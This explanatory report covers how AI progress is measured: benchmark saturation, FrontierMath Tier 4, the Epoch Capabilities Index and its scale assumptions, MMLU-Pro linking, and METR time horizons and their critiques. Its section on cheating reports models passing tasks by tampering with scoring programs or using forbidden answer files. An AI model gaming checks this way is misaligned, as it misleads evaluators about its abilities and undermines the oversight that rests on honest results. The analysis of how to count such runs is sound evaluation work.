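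The conversion can't recover information that the test never collected. At 50 percent, a small gain in capability moves the score about 14 times as much as the same gain does at 98 percent. Random error in the score also shrinks near the ceiling, but not by enough to compensate. On a 100-question test with *a* = 2, the standard error of the estimated capability is 0.10 units for a model in the middle of the range and 0.38 for the model at 98 percent. The test would need about 1,400 questions to measure the stronger model as precisely as it measures the weaker one with 100. The same problem occurs at the bottom of the range, where a test on which every model scores zero can't distinguish a model that can almost do the tasks from one that is far from able to do them.

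### How common saturation is

Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. A broader study, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), examined 60 text-based benchmarks for features that kept some of them useful for longer. It defines a benchmark as saturated when the leading models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level the benchmark allows. If the leading scores are indistinguishable but low, the study calls the benchmark stagnated, since a new kind of model might still pull ahead.

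To measure saturation, the team took the five best scores on each benchmark and divided the gap between the first and the fifth by its standard error. They then turned this ratio *R* into an index between 0 and 1:

$$S_{\text{index}}=e^{-R^2}$$

The index is close to 1 when the gap between first and fifth place is small compared with the noise. The team counts an index of at least 0.7 as high saturation. At 0.7, the gap is about 0.6 standard errors. The index was at least 0.7 for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and at least 0.9 for 14 of those.

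The figure of "nearly half" depends on some debatable choices. The benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. To keep the largest from dominating, the team calculated the standard error as if each benchmark had only the square root of its real number of questions, so a test with 10,000 questions counts as having 100. If the top five models on that test all score around 90 percent, a gap of 2.5 points between first and fifth puts it in the high-saturation group. By the usual formula, the same gap is about six standard errors, which is a clear difference. When the team used the full number of questions instead, only 18.3 percent of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of the five saturation categories, although their order hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92). The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how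 many are saturated. The index also uses the best observed score as the ceiling, so it doesn't distinguish a saturated benchmark from one on which progress has stagnated.

Saturation was somewhat more common among older benchmarks, rising from 42.9 percent of those released in the previous two years to 54.5 percent of those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant by itself. When the team considered all the features together, age and size were the two most consistent predictors, with larger tests less saturated. The link with size comes partly from the formula, because a larger test has a smaller standard error and so a lower index for the same gap. But a test with more questions can also separate models that are closer together.

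Several popular safeguards made no detectable difference. Benchmarks that required free-form answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones. Multilingual tests looked more durable than English ones, but they were 16 months younger on average. Secret test sets didn't seem to help either, which Akhtar and colleagues take as a warning against relying on secrecy. But only four of the 60 benchmarks had them, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit. Tests written by experts held up better than others of a similar age. The team also recommends replacing questions regularly and deciding in advance when to revise or retire a test.

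If a benchmark is a valid measure of a well-defined task, saturation may mean that models have mastered the task. Whether or not they have, forecasters can no longer use the benchmark to tell if the next model is better.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

A benchmark can go from nearly impossible to useless in little more than a year. Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics problems. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best score was about 5 percent, or two or three problems, according to a later account by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

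Scores then rose quickly. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 was still below 10 percent in early 2026. By the middle of the year, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached about 75 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 88. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent. QbitAI reported that Astra then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

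The first and last of these scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, which it said dealt with errors in 42 percent of all the problems. The correction can't account for much of the rise unless it turned many of a model's wrong answers into right ones. Tier 4 of the new version has 43 problems, so a model that had solved three of the original problems would score 7 percent if all three survived and its other answers were still wrong. The correction matters much more for high scores. If errors were as common in Tier 4 as in FrontierMath overall, and if each one had made the answer key wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored about 58 percent on the original version. Forecasters might then have seen scores level off at around 60 percent and concluded that AI had reached its limit in mathematics.

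Tier 4 has so few problems that, well before it saturated, it also became too imprecise to distinguish models with similar scores. Fable 5's 13-point lead over GPT-5.5 amounts to five or six problems. If we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 8 points, so the lead is not statistically significant by the usual standard. Comparing the models problem by problem would be more precise, because both attempted the same problems.

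METR's suite of timed tasks for AI agents has also hit a ceiling, so the problem extends beyond exam-style questions. A forecaster who wants a trend line longer than two or three years has to join scores from several tests.

### Joining tests through the models they share

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this with the logistic model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method at Epoch AI with funding and two co-authors from Google DeepMind. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. The benchmarks can still be joined wherever the same model has scores on more than one of them.

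As an example of how scores are joined, suppose models P, Q and R appeared in successive years. P took only an old test, R took only a new one, and Q took both. We assume for now that both tests have a slope of 1, and we set the old test's difficulty at 0.

1. P scored 27 percent on the old test. The log-odds are −1, so P's capability is −1.
2. Q scored 88 percent on the old test, which gives log-odds of 2 and a capability of 2.
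3. Q scored 27 percent on the new test, so Q is 1 unit below the new test's difficulty. That difficulty must be 3.
4. R scored 73 percent on the new test, which puts it 1 unit above the difficulty, at 4.

P and R are therefore 5 units apart, although they never took the same test. The method also predicts that P would score about 2 percent on the new test and R about 98 percent on the old one.

No set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes fits real scores perfectly, so a computer looks for the set that fits them best overall. Ho and colleagues minimised the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version, which is Bayesian. It starts from a wide range of possible values, narrows the range using the scores, and reports the average and a 90 percent interval. Each benchmark gets its own level of noise. Neither version uses release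 dates or training compute, so a steady rise in the estimated capabilities over time isn't built into the method.

Benchmark scores alone can't determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense language understanding, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI now fixes it by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

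On this scale, slopes help explain why some benchmarks last much longer than others. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming on unusual data, with the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but the slope is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. A model must gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20 to 80 percent on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. The frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the best models would make that gain in about two and a half years on WeirdML and in less than one year on ARC-AGI.

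### When too few models connect two tests

In the example, only Q links the two tests. If a better harness had raised Q's score on the new test from 27 to 38 percent, that test would seem half a unit easier. The estimates for R and every other model tested only on the new test would then fall by half a unit.

One shared model also can't determine the slope. The same four scores fit just as well if the new test is twice as steep:

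| Model | Old test | New test | Capability if both slopes are 1 | Capability if the new slope is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 27% | not taken | −1 | −1 |
| Q | 88% | 27% | 2 | 2 |
| R | not taken | 73% | 4 | 3 |

The gain from P to Q is 3 units, and the gain from Q to R is either 2 units or 1. Progress slowed in both cases, but we can't say whether by a third or by two thirds.

Testing P on the new benchmark wouldn't help much. P should score about 2 percent with the shallower slope and 0.1 percent with the steeper one, and on a 50-question test either could easily come out as zero. A model a little better than Q, with a capability of 2.5, would be much more useful because it should score 38 percent with the shallower slope and 50 percent with the steeper one. Linking two tests well therefore requires several models that score in the middle on both. Epoch AI includes a model in the ECI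 only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 percent, after adjusting for guessing.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge a related bias in new benchmarks. The method probably overestimates the difficulty of a very hard test, because few models do well on it at first and nearly all its scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve. The links between organisations can also be weak. According to the web notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic calculates its own version of the index for safety evaluations, using internal tests as well as public ones. Few results connect the internal tests to the public ones, so Anthropic's values can't be compared directly with the public ECI.

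Sometimes old and new scores can't be linked. The website Globaia used to chart AI progress with an index from Artificial Analysis. Version 5 of that index re-scored only the newest models, so the chart could no longer go back to 2023, and Globaia switched to the ECI in November 2026.

### The series from GPT-4 onward

By late 2026 the index combined 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The table below lists some of the main points in the series. The first and last values are from Globaia's chart of Epoch AI's data, and the Gemini 3 Pro value is from an earlier Epoch AI table.

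| Model | Release | ECI | Uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 122 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0 to 138.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 142.6 to 147.3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 | 151.5 to 158.4 |
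| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | |

Small differences between neighbouring models are weak evidence that one is better than the other. The intervals for o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro overlap, for example, as do those for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. Gemini 3 Pro's interval extends further above its estimate than below it, as we would expect when many tests can show that a model is at least this good but few are hard enough to show that it isn't better.

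The values also change when Epoch AI adds data, because it re-estimates all of them from scratch. The table combines different editions, so a gap between rows may be off by a few points. For example, the 2025 paper gave GPT-4 a capability of 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81 and GPT-5 (on its high reasoning setting) 2.65. On a scale that puts the last two at 130 and 150, GPT-4 scores 125, compared with 122 in Globaia's later chart. The gain from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet is therefore 5 points in the paper and 8 in the chart. In both editions, the frontier moved faster from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 than from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about 4.3 times as fast in the paper and 2.7 times as fast in the chart.

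Putting all of a model's abilities into one number also loses information. Ho and colleagues found that, on benchmarks with more than 40 results, their capability estimates explained 81 percent of the variation in scores on average, so one number does summarise a lot. But the errors followed a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which includes images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A model's ECI therefore depends partly on how many coding and image tests are in the collection. If Epoch AI split one benchmark in two, that benchmark would count roughly double. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* shows how much the selection matters. It keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index but re-estimates each model's capability from its software or mathematics scores alone.

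### Whether the units mean anything

Even if the ECI always put models in the right order, its scores might not show how far apart the models are. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness has this limitation. Diamond, at 10, scratches corundum, at 9, and corundum scratches topaz, at 8, but direct measurements show that the gap between diamond and corundum is several times the gap between corundum and topaz. The Mohs scale is ordinal, which means it gives only the order. Degrees Celsius form an interval scale, on which a step of one unit is the same size everywhere. A claim that AI improved twice as fast in one year as in another requires an interval scale.

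Critics call this the y-axis problem, after the vertical axis of the charts, and argue that no current measure of AI capability solves it. It is easiest to see with ordinary scores, where the size of a gain depends on the designers' choice of problems as well as on the model. If 40 of the 100 problems on a coding test require keeping track of a very long file, a model that acquires this skill gains up to 40 points. If the designers had included only ten such problems, the same improvement would have added at most ten points.

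Combining many tests averages out some of these choices, but it requires an assumption about the shape of the curve. The logistic curve is convenient and conventional, but other S-shaped curves often fit about as well. The next table shows the steps in capability between the five scores from the first example under three curves, with the first step set to 1 for each. The probit curve is based on the normal distribution. The complementary log-log curve rises slowly at first and levels off abruptly near the top.

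| Assumed curve | 2% to 12% | 12% to 50% | 50% to 88% | 88% to 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Probit | 1 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1 |
| Complementary log-log | 1 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.33 |

Progress was steady under the first curve and slowed by two thirds under the last, although the five scores were the same. Under a mirror image of the last curve, progress would speed up threefold.

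Overlapping tests can help to choose between the curves. Models near the ceiling of an easy test may be in the middle of a harder one, and the right curve should give the same gaps in ability between them on both. This works only if all the tests share one shape of curve and differ just in difficulty and slope, as the ECI assumes. We have little reason to expect this of tests as different as multiple-choice questions and week-long programming tasks. If each test could have its own shape, we could learn the order of the models from the scores and not much more.

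The choice of tests can also depend on what new models do well. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that aren't yet saturated, according to its *FAQ*. This is sensible, since saturated ones add little, but designers also tend to write tests that separate the latest models, often in fields where those models have recently become strong. The general ability that the index measures may then gradually shift towards those fields, and some of the apparent progress would come from that shift. Critics suggest this may have contributed to the faster growth that Epoch AI finds from 2024, when companies introduced models trained to reason at length and benchmark designers turned to reasoning tests.

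If all benchmarks had the same slope and fitted the logistic curve exactly, one unit of capability would always multiply a model's odds of success by the same number, whichever test it took. That would be a real interval scale of success on test questions. But we would still have to decide whether doubling the odds of solving a mathematics problem is the same amount of improvement in mathematics for a beginner as for an expert, and we couldn't determine that from the scores.

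Epoch AI accepts part of this in its reply. It calls absolute ECI values meaningless but maintains that the scale is linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150, and a change in the trend's slope means that progress has sped up or slowed down. It adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. When it launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent can complete. On that basis, linear growth in ECI corresponds to exponential growth in time horizon, and the 20-point gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 corresponds to four doublings, or a sixteenfold increase.

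The weak part of this reply is the claim that equal steps are equally impressive, because it rests on the assumed curve. A better defence is that many useful forecasts don't need equal units. A forecaster can extend the ECI trend, convert the result back into an expected score on a particular test, and check the prediction when new models appear. If these predictions keep coming true, the scale is useful for forecasting whether or not its units correspond to anything deeper. The ImageNet results supported using percentage error rather than percentage points for the same reason.

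Some comparisons need only the order in which the index ranks models. If American companies first reached an ECI of 145 in spring 2025 and another country's companies reached it ten months later, the lag is ten months however we stretch the scale. Stretching the scale also doesn't change how much the computing power needed to reach a fixed level falls in a year. Time and computing power have natural units, so we need the index only to identify models of the same level.

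Claims about acceleration are more vulnerable, because they compare different parts of the scale. If a forecaster tries several reasonable curves and selections of tests, and progress looks faster under all of them, that is decent evidence that something changed. The exact factor by which it sped up deserves much less trust, as the two editions of the ECI show.

### From MMLU to MMLU-Pro

The choice of scale has practical consequences when a benchmark gets a harder successor. MMLU-Pro replaced MMLU, the college-level multiple-choice test, once the leading models' scores had bunched near the top. To continue the old line on the new test, a forecaster has to know how much a gain on MMLU is worth on MMLU-Pro. Costa, whose preprint also examined METR's change of version, compared six models that had taken both tests. He fitted a straight line between the two sets of scores after transforming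 them in four different ways:

| How the scores are expressed | Slope from MMLU to MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|
| Log-odds (logistic curve) | 0.976 |
| Probit | 1.043 |
| Percentage points | 1.312 |
| Logarithm of the score | 1.984 |

A slope of 1 means that MMLU-Pro is just a harder version of the same scale, so a forecaster could join the lines by shifting one of them. Costa found a slope of roughly 1 with log-odds and probit. With the same scores from the same six models, models seem to improve almost a third faster on MMLU-Pro in percentage points, and almost twice as fast on a logarithmic scale.

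For small steps, the choice of method makes little difference. Suppose a model scores 80 percent on MMLU and 60 on MMLU-Pro. If its successor reaches 85 on MMLU, all four methods predict a score between 66 and 68 on MMLU-Pro. If a later model reaches 95, the percentage-point line predicts 80 and the log-odds line predicts 87. At a perfect 100 on MMLU, the percentage-point line predicts 86 on MMLU-Pro, whereas the log-odds line reaches 97 before MMLU gets to 99. The predictions differ most for models beyond the range that the shared models covered, which are the models forecasters want to know about.

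There is good reason to prefer log-odds or probit here, because both keep scores from exceeding 100 percent, while straight lines in percentage points eventually go past it. Costa points out that this doesn't make either of them uniquely correct. His sample is also too small to show that the slope is 1. The 95 percent interval for the log-odds slope runs from 0.793 to 1.159, so a gain in log-odds on the old test could correspond to a gain about a fifth smaller or a sixth larger on the new one. MMLU-Pro also has different questions and answer options and demands more reasoning, so models trained to reason may gain more on it, which no transformation can correct.

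Costa recommends planning how to link the old and new tests' scores before retiring the old test. The benchmark's owners would choose models from several companies, spread across the range of old scores, and run all of them on both versions. This would cost much less than writing the new questions, but the owners have to do it while some models still score in the middle of both tests.

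## Task length as a measure of capability

METR measures capability in human working time, which already has a unit, whereas Epoch AI had to choose the zero and unit of the ECI. The length of a task is the time a skilled person needs for it, and a model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) treats this as item response theory with human time in place of the unobserved difficulty. The unit is fixed, but the scale still depends on how closely human time tracks difficulty for AI. If that relationship differs between short and long tasks, a doubling of the horizon won't always represent the same amount of progress.

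### From timed tasks to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, most of them in software, cybersecurity and machine learning. The tasks had to range widely in length so that one suite could measure both GPT-2, a 2019 model that could only continue a text, and the agents of 2025.

| Example task | Time for a skilled person |
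|---|---|
| Pick out the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a script to convert data, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster | 8 hours |

Sixty-six of the tasks are single steps that take between 1 and 30 seconds. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of tasks lasting from about a minute to 30 hours, and seven are eight-hour research problems from RE-Bench, a machine-learning benchmark. METR groups similar tasks into families, such as crosswords of different sizes. A model that can make one crossword can probably make another, so METR gives less weight to tasks from large families.

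Each task has instructions, any files the solver needs, and a program that scores the result. METR recruited professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average and timed them on most of the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. On the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. METR discards the failures and takes the geometric mean of the times for the successful attempts, which reduces the effect of one slow person. If three people need 1, 1 and 8 hours, the ordinary average is 3 hours 20 minutes but the geometric mean is 2 hours. For tasks with too few successes, METR uses an expert's estimate.

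A model then receives the same instructions and works alone, usually several times on each task. METR doesn't count how long the model takes. It records only whether each run succeeded, and then fits a curve to each model's results:

$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)}=\alpha-\beta\log_2 t$$

Here *p*(*t*) is the chance of success on a task that takes people a time *t*. This is the logistic curve again, with human time as the measure of difficulty. A higher *α* means a more capable model, and *β* is the amount by which the log-odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate *q*:

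$$H_q=2^{\left(\alpha-\ln\frac{q}{1-q}\right)/\beta}$$

On the original suite, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent and 27 minutes at 80 percent. These two points determine the whole curve. The log-odds of success rise from 0 to 1.386 as task length falls from 289 minutes to 27, which is 3.42 halvings, so *β* is 1.386/3.42, or 0.405, and *α* is 3.31 with time in minutes. Each doubling of task length reduces the odds of success by a third.

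| Human time | 1 min | 27 min | 1 h | 4 h 49 min | 16 h | 40 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success on the fitted curve | 96% | 80% | 71% | 50% | 33% | 22% |

This slope is shallow, so the model still occasionally fails one-minute tasks but should also complete some tasks that take a person a week. A slope twice as steep, with the same 50 percent horizon, would raise the 80 percent horizon from 27 minutes to 88.

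A model that succeeds 50 percent of the time on tasks of a given length might solve each task in half of its runs, or it might always solve half of the tasks and never solve the rest. The horizon is the same in both cases, because the curve averages over tasks as well as runs. In the first case, a user could overcome the unreliability by running the model several times and checking the results, but repeated runs wouldn't help with tasks the model can never solve.

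### What the hours mean

A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person five hours. People often misread it as the length of time a model can work unattended, but a model might finish such a task in ten minutes, or run for a whole day and fail.

A time horizon doesn't measure the share of a job that a model can do. A model with a five-hour horizon could still be unable to do a job that consists entirely of one-hour tasks. METR's tasks come with nearly everything the solver needs to know, whereas an employee fixing a bug may rely on years of experience with the same program and know which customers are waiting for the repair. METR's tasks also don't involve working with other people, and few of them can be ruined by a single mistake.

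David Rein, a METR researcher and co-author of the paper, discussed what task length measures in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an AXRP interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan. Filan pointed out that people who can solve a simple differential equation may take about as long as other people take to multiply two two-digit numbers by hand. The equation seems harder, but timing only people who can do each task hides the difference. Rein replied that other benchmarks already measure how much expertise a problem requires. Models could answer Olympiad mathematics questions that very few people can solve, yet they often failed at mundane tasks with many steps. METR wanted to measure something closer to the number of actions a task requires, although Rein called this speculative.

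METR gives a similar reason in its blog post *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), saying that agents seem to struggle with long sequences of actions more than with the individual steps. The time a task took humans strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it. But some of METR's long tasks are long because they require specialist knowledge. Rein mentioned one that requires finding two inputs that give the same output in a modified version of MD5, an old method for computing digital fingerprints. He said it depended more on expertise than on a long series of actions.

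### The measurements up to mid-2026

METR has used several versions of its task suite, so the same model can have more than one horizon. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on LessWrong, collects the original-suite values for o3, Grok 4 and GPT-5. The GPT-4 value comes from Nguyen and Fithian, and the rest come from METR.

| Model | Released | Original suite, 50% | Original suite, 80% | Suite 1.1, 50% |
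|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | | | about 4 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | about 50 min | | 1 h |
| o3 | 2025 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 1 h 50 min | | |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 3 h 34 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | | | about 12 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | | | at least 16 h |

The original suite was running out of hard tasks by the end of 2025. In January 2026 METR introduced suite 1.1, which has 228 tasks in 79 families. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. With the announcement, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, and some were too far behind the leaders to affect the trend. Most of the new estimates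 fell within the old confidence intervals, but these are wide enough to allow large changes. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 56 percent although the model was the same.

In March 2026 METR corrected an error in its statistical modelling, lowering the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. This would reduce the January value for Opus 4.5 from 5 hours 20 minutes to no less than 4 hours 16 minutes. Forecasters who combine values from different months should check that all of them include the correction.

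Having so few long tasks creates much more uncertainty. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 95 percent interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. To see roughly how an interval can be that wide, suppose a model passes half of 31 independent long tasks and its curve has the same slope as Opus 4.5's. The standard error of its log-odds is 0.36, which corresponds to 0.89 doublings of task length, so a 95 percent interval would extend by a factor of about 3.3 in each direction. With only 14 tasks, the factor would be about 6. The real interval extends further upwards than downwards because the suite has many tasks short enough to show that the horizon is at least a few hours, but few long enough to rule out a horizon of several days.

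METR knew it needed longer tasks. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), it described suite 1.1 as already nearly saturated, a month after introducing it. By April, the journalist Timothy B. Lee was warning in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that the chart might soon be obsolete. METR calls measurements above 16 hours on this suite unreliable, so the value for Claude Mythos Preview is only a lower bound.

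### When a model cheats

Cheating can also make a model's horizon hard to measure. A model cheats when it gets a passing score without doing the work, for example by tampering with the scoring program or finding the answer in a file it wasn't meant to use. In June 2026, METR published three values for the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how METR counted the runs in which the model had cheated. METR did not consider the figures robust.

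A tester can count such a run as a failure, count it as a success or leave it out. Suppose a model makes 20 runs on 16-hour tasks. It succeeds honestly in 8, cheats in 6 and fails in 6. We can convert each success rate into a horizon by using the slope from Opus 4.5's curve:

| Treatment of the 6 cheating runs | Success rate | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 8 of 20 (40%) | 8 h |
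| Leave out | 8 of 14 (57%) | 26 h |
| Count as successes | 14 of 20 (70%) | 68 h |

Every row uses the same runs, yet the highest horizon is more than eight times the lowest. Shallow slopes widen this gap, because a small change in the success rate then corresponds to a large change in task length.

The best way to count runs in which the model cheated depends on what the forecaster wants to know. Counting them as failures makes sense if the question is whether a customer would get a working program, but it may underestimate a model that could have done the work honestly if the tester had stopped it from cheating. Excluding them avoids the choice between success and failure, but gives a fair estimate only if the model cheats as often on tasks it can do as on tasks it can't. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, most of the excluded runs would have been failures, and the estimate is too high.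 Counting them as successes measures how well the model can beat the scoring program, which is worth knowing for safety but is a different ability from doing the task.

Better task design could remove much of the ambiguity, because a scoring program that models can't tamper with leaves fewer runs to classify. Until then, forecasters should treat cheating the same way for every model on a trend line. If they count it as success for new models and failure for old ones, some of the apparent progress will come from the change of rule.

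### The new suite of November 2026

METR published results from a new suite, TH2, on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present them as evidence about how far AI could speed up AI research and warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. Models did worse on the new tasks that test judgement.

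The lengths of the added long tasks are estimates, perhaps because timing people on them would be expensive. At the $50 to $100 an hour that HCAST's testers received, four attempts at a 40-hour task would cost between $8,000 and $16,000 before bonuses. If half the attempts failed, as they did on the earlier tasks, METR would have only two usable times. A hundred such tasks would cost around a million dollars and take some 16,000 hours of professionals' time.

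The best-known result is that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. A working week is about 40 hours, at least two and a half times the limit of what METR could reliably measure with suite 1.1. The source, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), is a news article that cites The Information. It gives a rounded figure without an uncertainty interval, so the result shows little more than the approximate scale of the horizon.

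A forecaster also can't add Astra's result of a working week directly to the line of earlier measurements. The new suite has different tasks and relies more on estimated times, so part of any rise could be due to the change of suite. As with any change of test, measuring that part requires models tested on both suites.

### Can we trust the human times?

In *Against the METR graph*, published in the magazine Transformer, Nathan Witkin concludes that the errors in METR's human completion times are so large that the chart can't support meaningful conclusions. He criticizes the choice of testers, how METR paid them and how few of them attempted each task.

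METR recruited its testers mainly through its employees' professional networks, and Witkin calculates that it had times from only about three successful attempts per HCAST task. He objects that we can't learn how long tasks take "humans" from such a small and unrepresentative sample. Rein answers that METR wanted people with reasonable expertise in each field, not a random sample of humanity, because most people would never do this kind of work and their times would be of little use. This justifies choosing professionals, but it doesn't show that the ones METR's employees know are typical.

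Witkin also objects that METR paid testers by the hour, which rewarded them for working slowly. METR offered bonuses, including one for the fastest tester on each task, but he thinks this was too uncertain to matter to the average person. The speed bonus equalled the hourly rate multiplied by the average time on the task. A tester who worked 10 percent more slowly than average would gain a tenth of that amount in pay, but would lose money on average if the delay reduced the chance of winning the bonus by more than 10 percentage points. With about three testers per task, each started with roughly a one in three chance of winning, so the pay scheme could have rewarded either slower or faster work.

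His best evidence comes from METR's own paper. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to solve real problems from METR's software as its maintainers did. If we measured tasks by the maintainers' times, Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes would shrink to between 16 and 58 minutes. METR also watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, testers spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

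Kwa and colleagues found that models' performance on these internal problems matched their time horizons when task length was the time contractors took. This is reasonable because a model starting a task is more like a new contractor than a maintainer who already knows the code. The horizon therefore reflects how long tasks take capable people who are new to a project. A company hoping to replace experienced staff should expect much less from the same model.

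Other errors make the human times too short. METR ignores failed attempts, although someone who gave up after six hours would presumably have needed longer to finish. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to see how much such choices matter. Accounting for failures raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The analysis is an unreviewed blog post, and AI wrote nearly all of its code.

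The same reanalysis tests Witkin's claim that METR's confidence intervals are far too narrow because they treat the human times as exact. When ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in those times, the intervals widened by only 14 percent, because many tasks contribute to each horizon and random errors on different tasks partly cancel out. But if every human time were wrong in the same direction, by as much as individual testers typically differ, the errors wouldn't cancel and horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

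METR had no valid human completion time for 29 percent of the tasks in suite 1.1, so it used an expert's estimate instead. As far as Rein could remember, the MD5 task was one of these. The estimates are probably worst for the longest tasks, because a two-week project can go wrong in ways that are hard to foresee, whereas an expert can judge a familiar ten-minute repair fairly well.

METR's defenders reply that the trend's slope stays the same if every human task time is wrong by the same factor. Kwa and colleagues make a similar argument about errors as large as a factor of ten. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation.

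Witkin answers that the errors may grow with task length. Suppose experts would also need 4 minutes for a task that took METR's testers 4 minutes, but only 64 minutes for one that took the testers 256 minutes. If a model's horizon rose from the shorter task to the longer one, it would have doubled six times on METR's scale but only four times on the experts' scale, so METR would have overestimated the growth rate by 50%. One such error would arise if METR had assigned stronger testers to harder tasks. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this and asked METR for the data. The trend seems robust to errors in single tasks and to a constant error, but we don't yet know whether it is robust to an error that grows with task length.

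Witkin also raises the possibility of contamination. METR keeps most of its tasks private, but about a third of the full HCAST collection has public solutions. He identified 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in METR's original suite and found that 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public tasks without solutions. Contamination is therefore possible for a large part of the suite, but we can't infer from these counts how much it raised scores, since a model may not have learned a solution that was on the web.

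### Are all doublings equal?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans reduces a model's log-odds of success by the same amount. To examine how difficulty for AI depends on human time, Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight line with a flexible curve. The curve was the same for all models and could bend to fit the data, but it was constrained so that longer tasks could never be easier. They estimated it from the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks of suite 1.1.

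The curve is close to a straight line for most lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task in the suite was hardly more difficult for models than a 2-minute one. Once a model can do the easier tasks in this range, it needs little further improvement to do the rest, and its horizon rises quickly. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their method also predicted models' successes better than METR's did when tested on data held back from the fitting.

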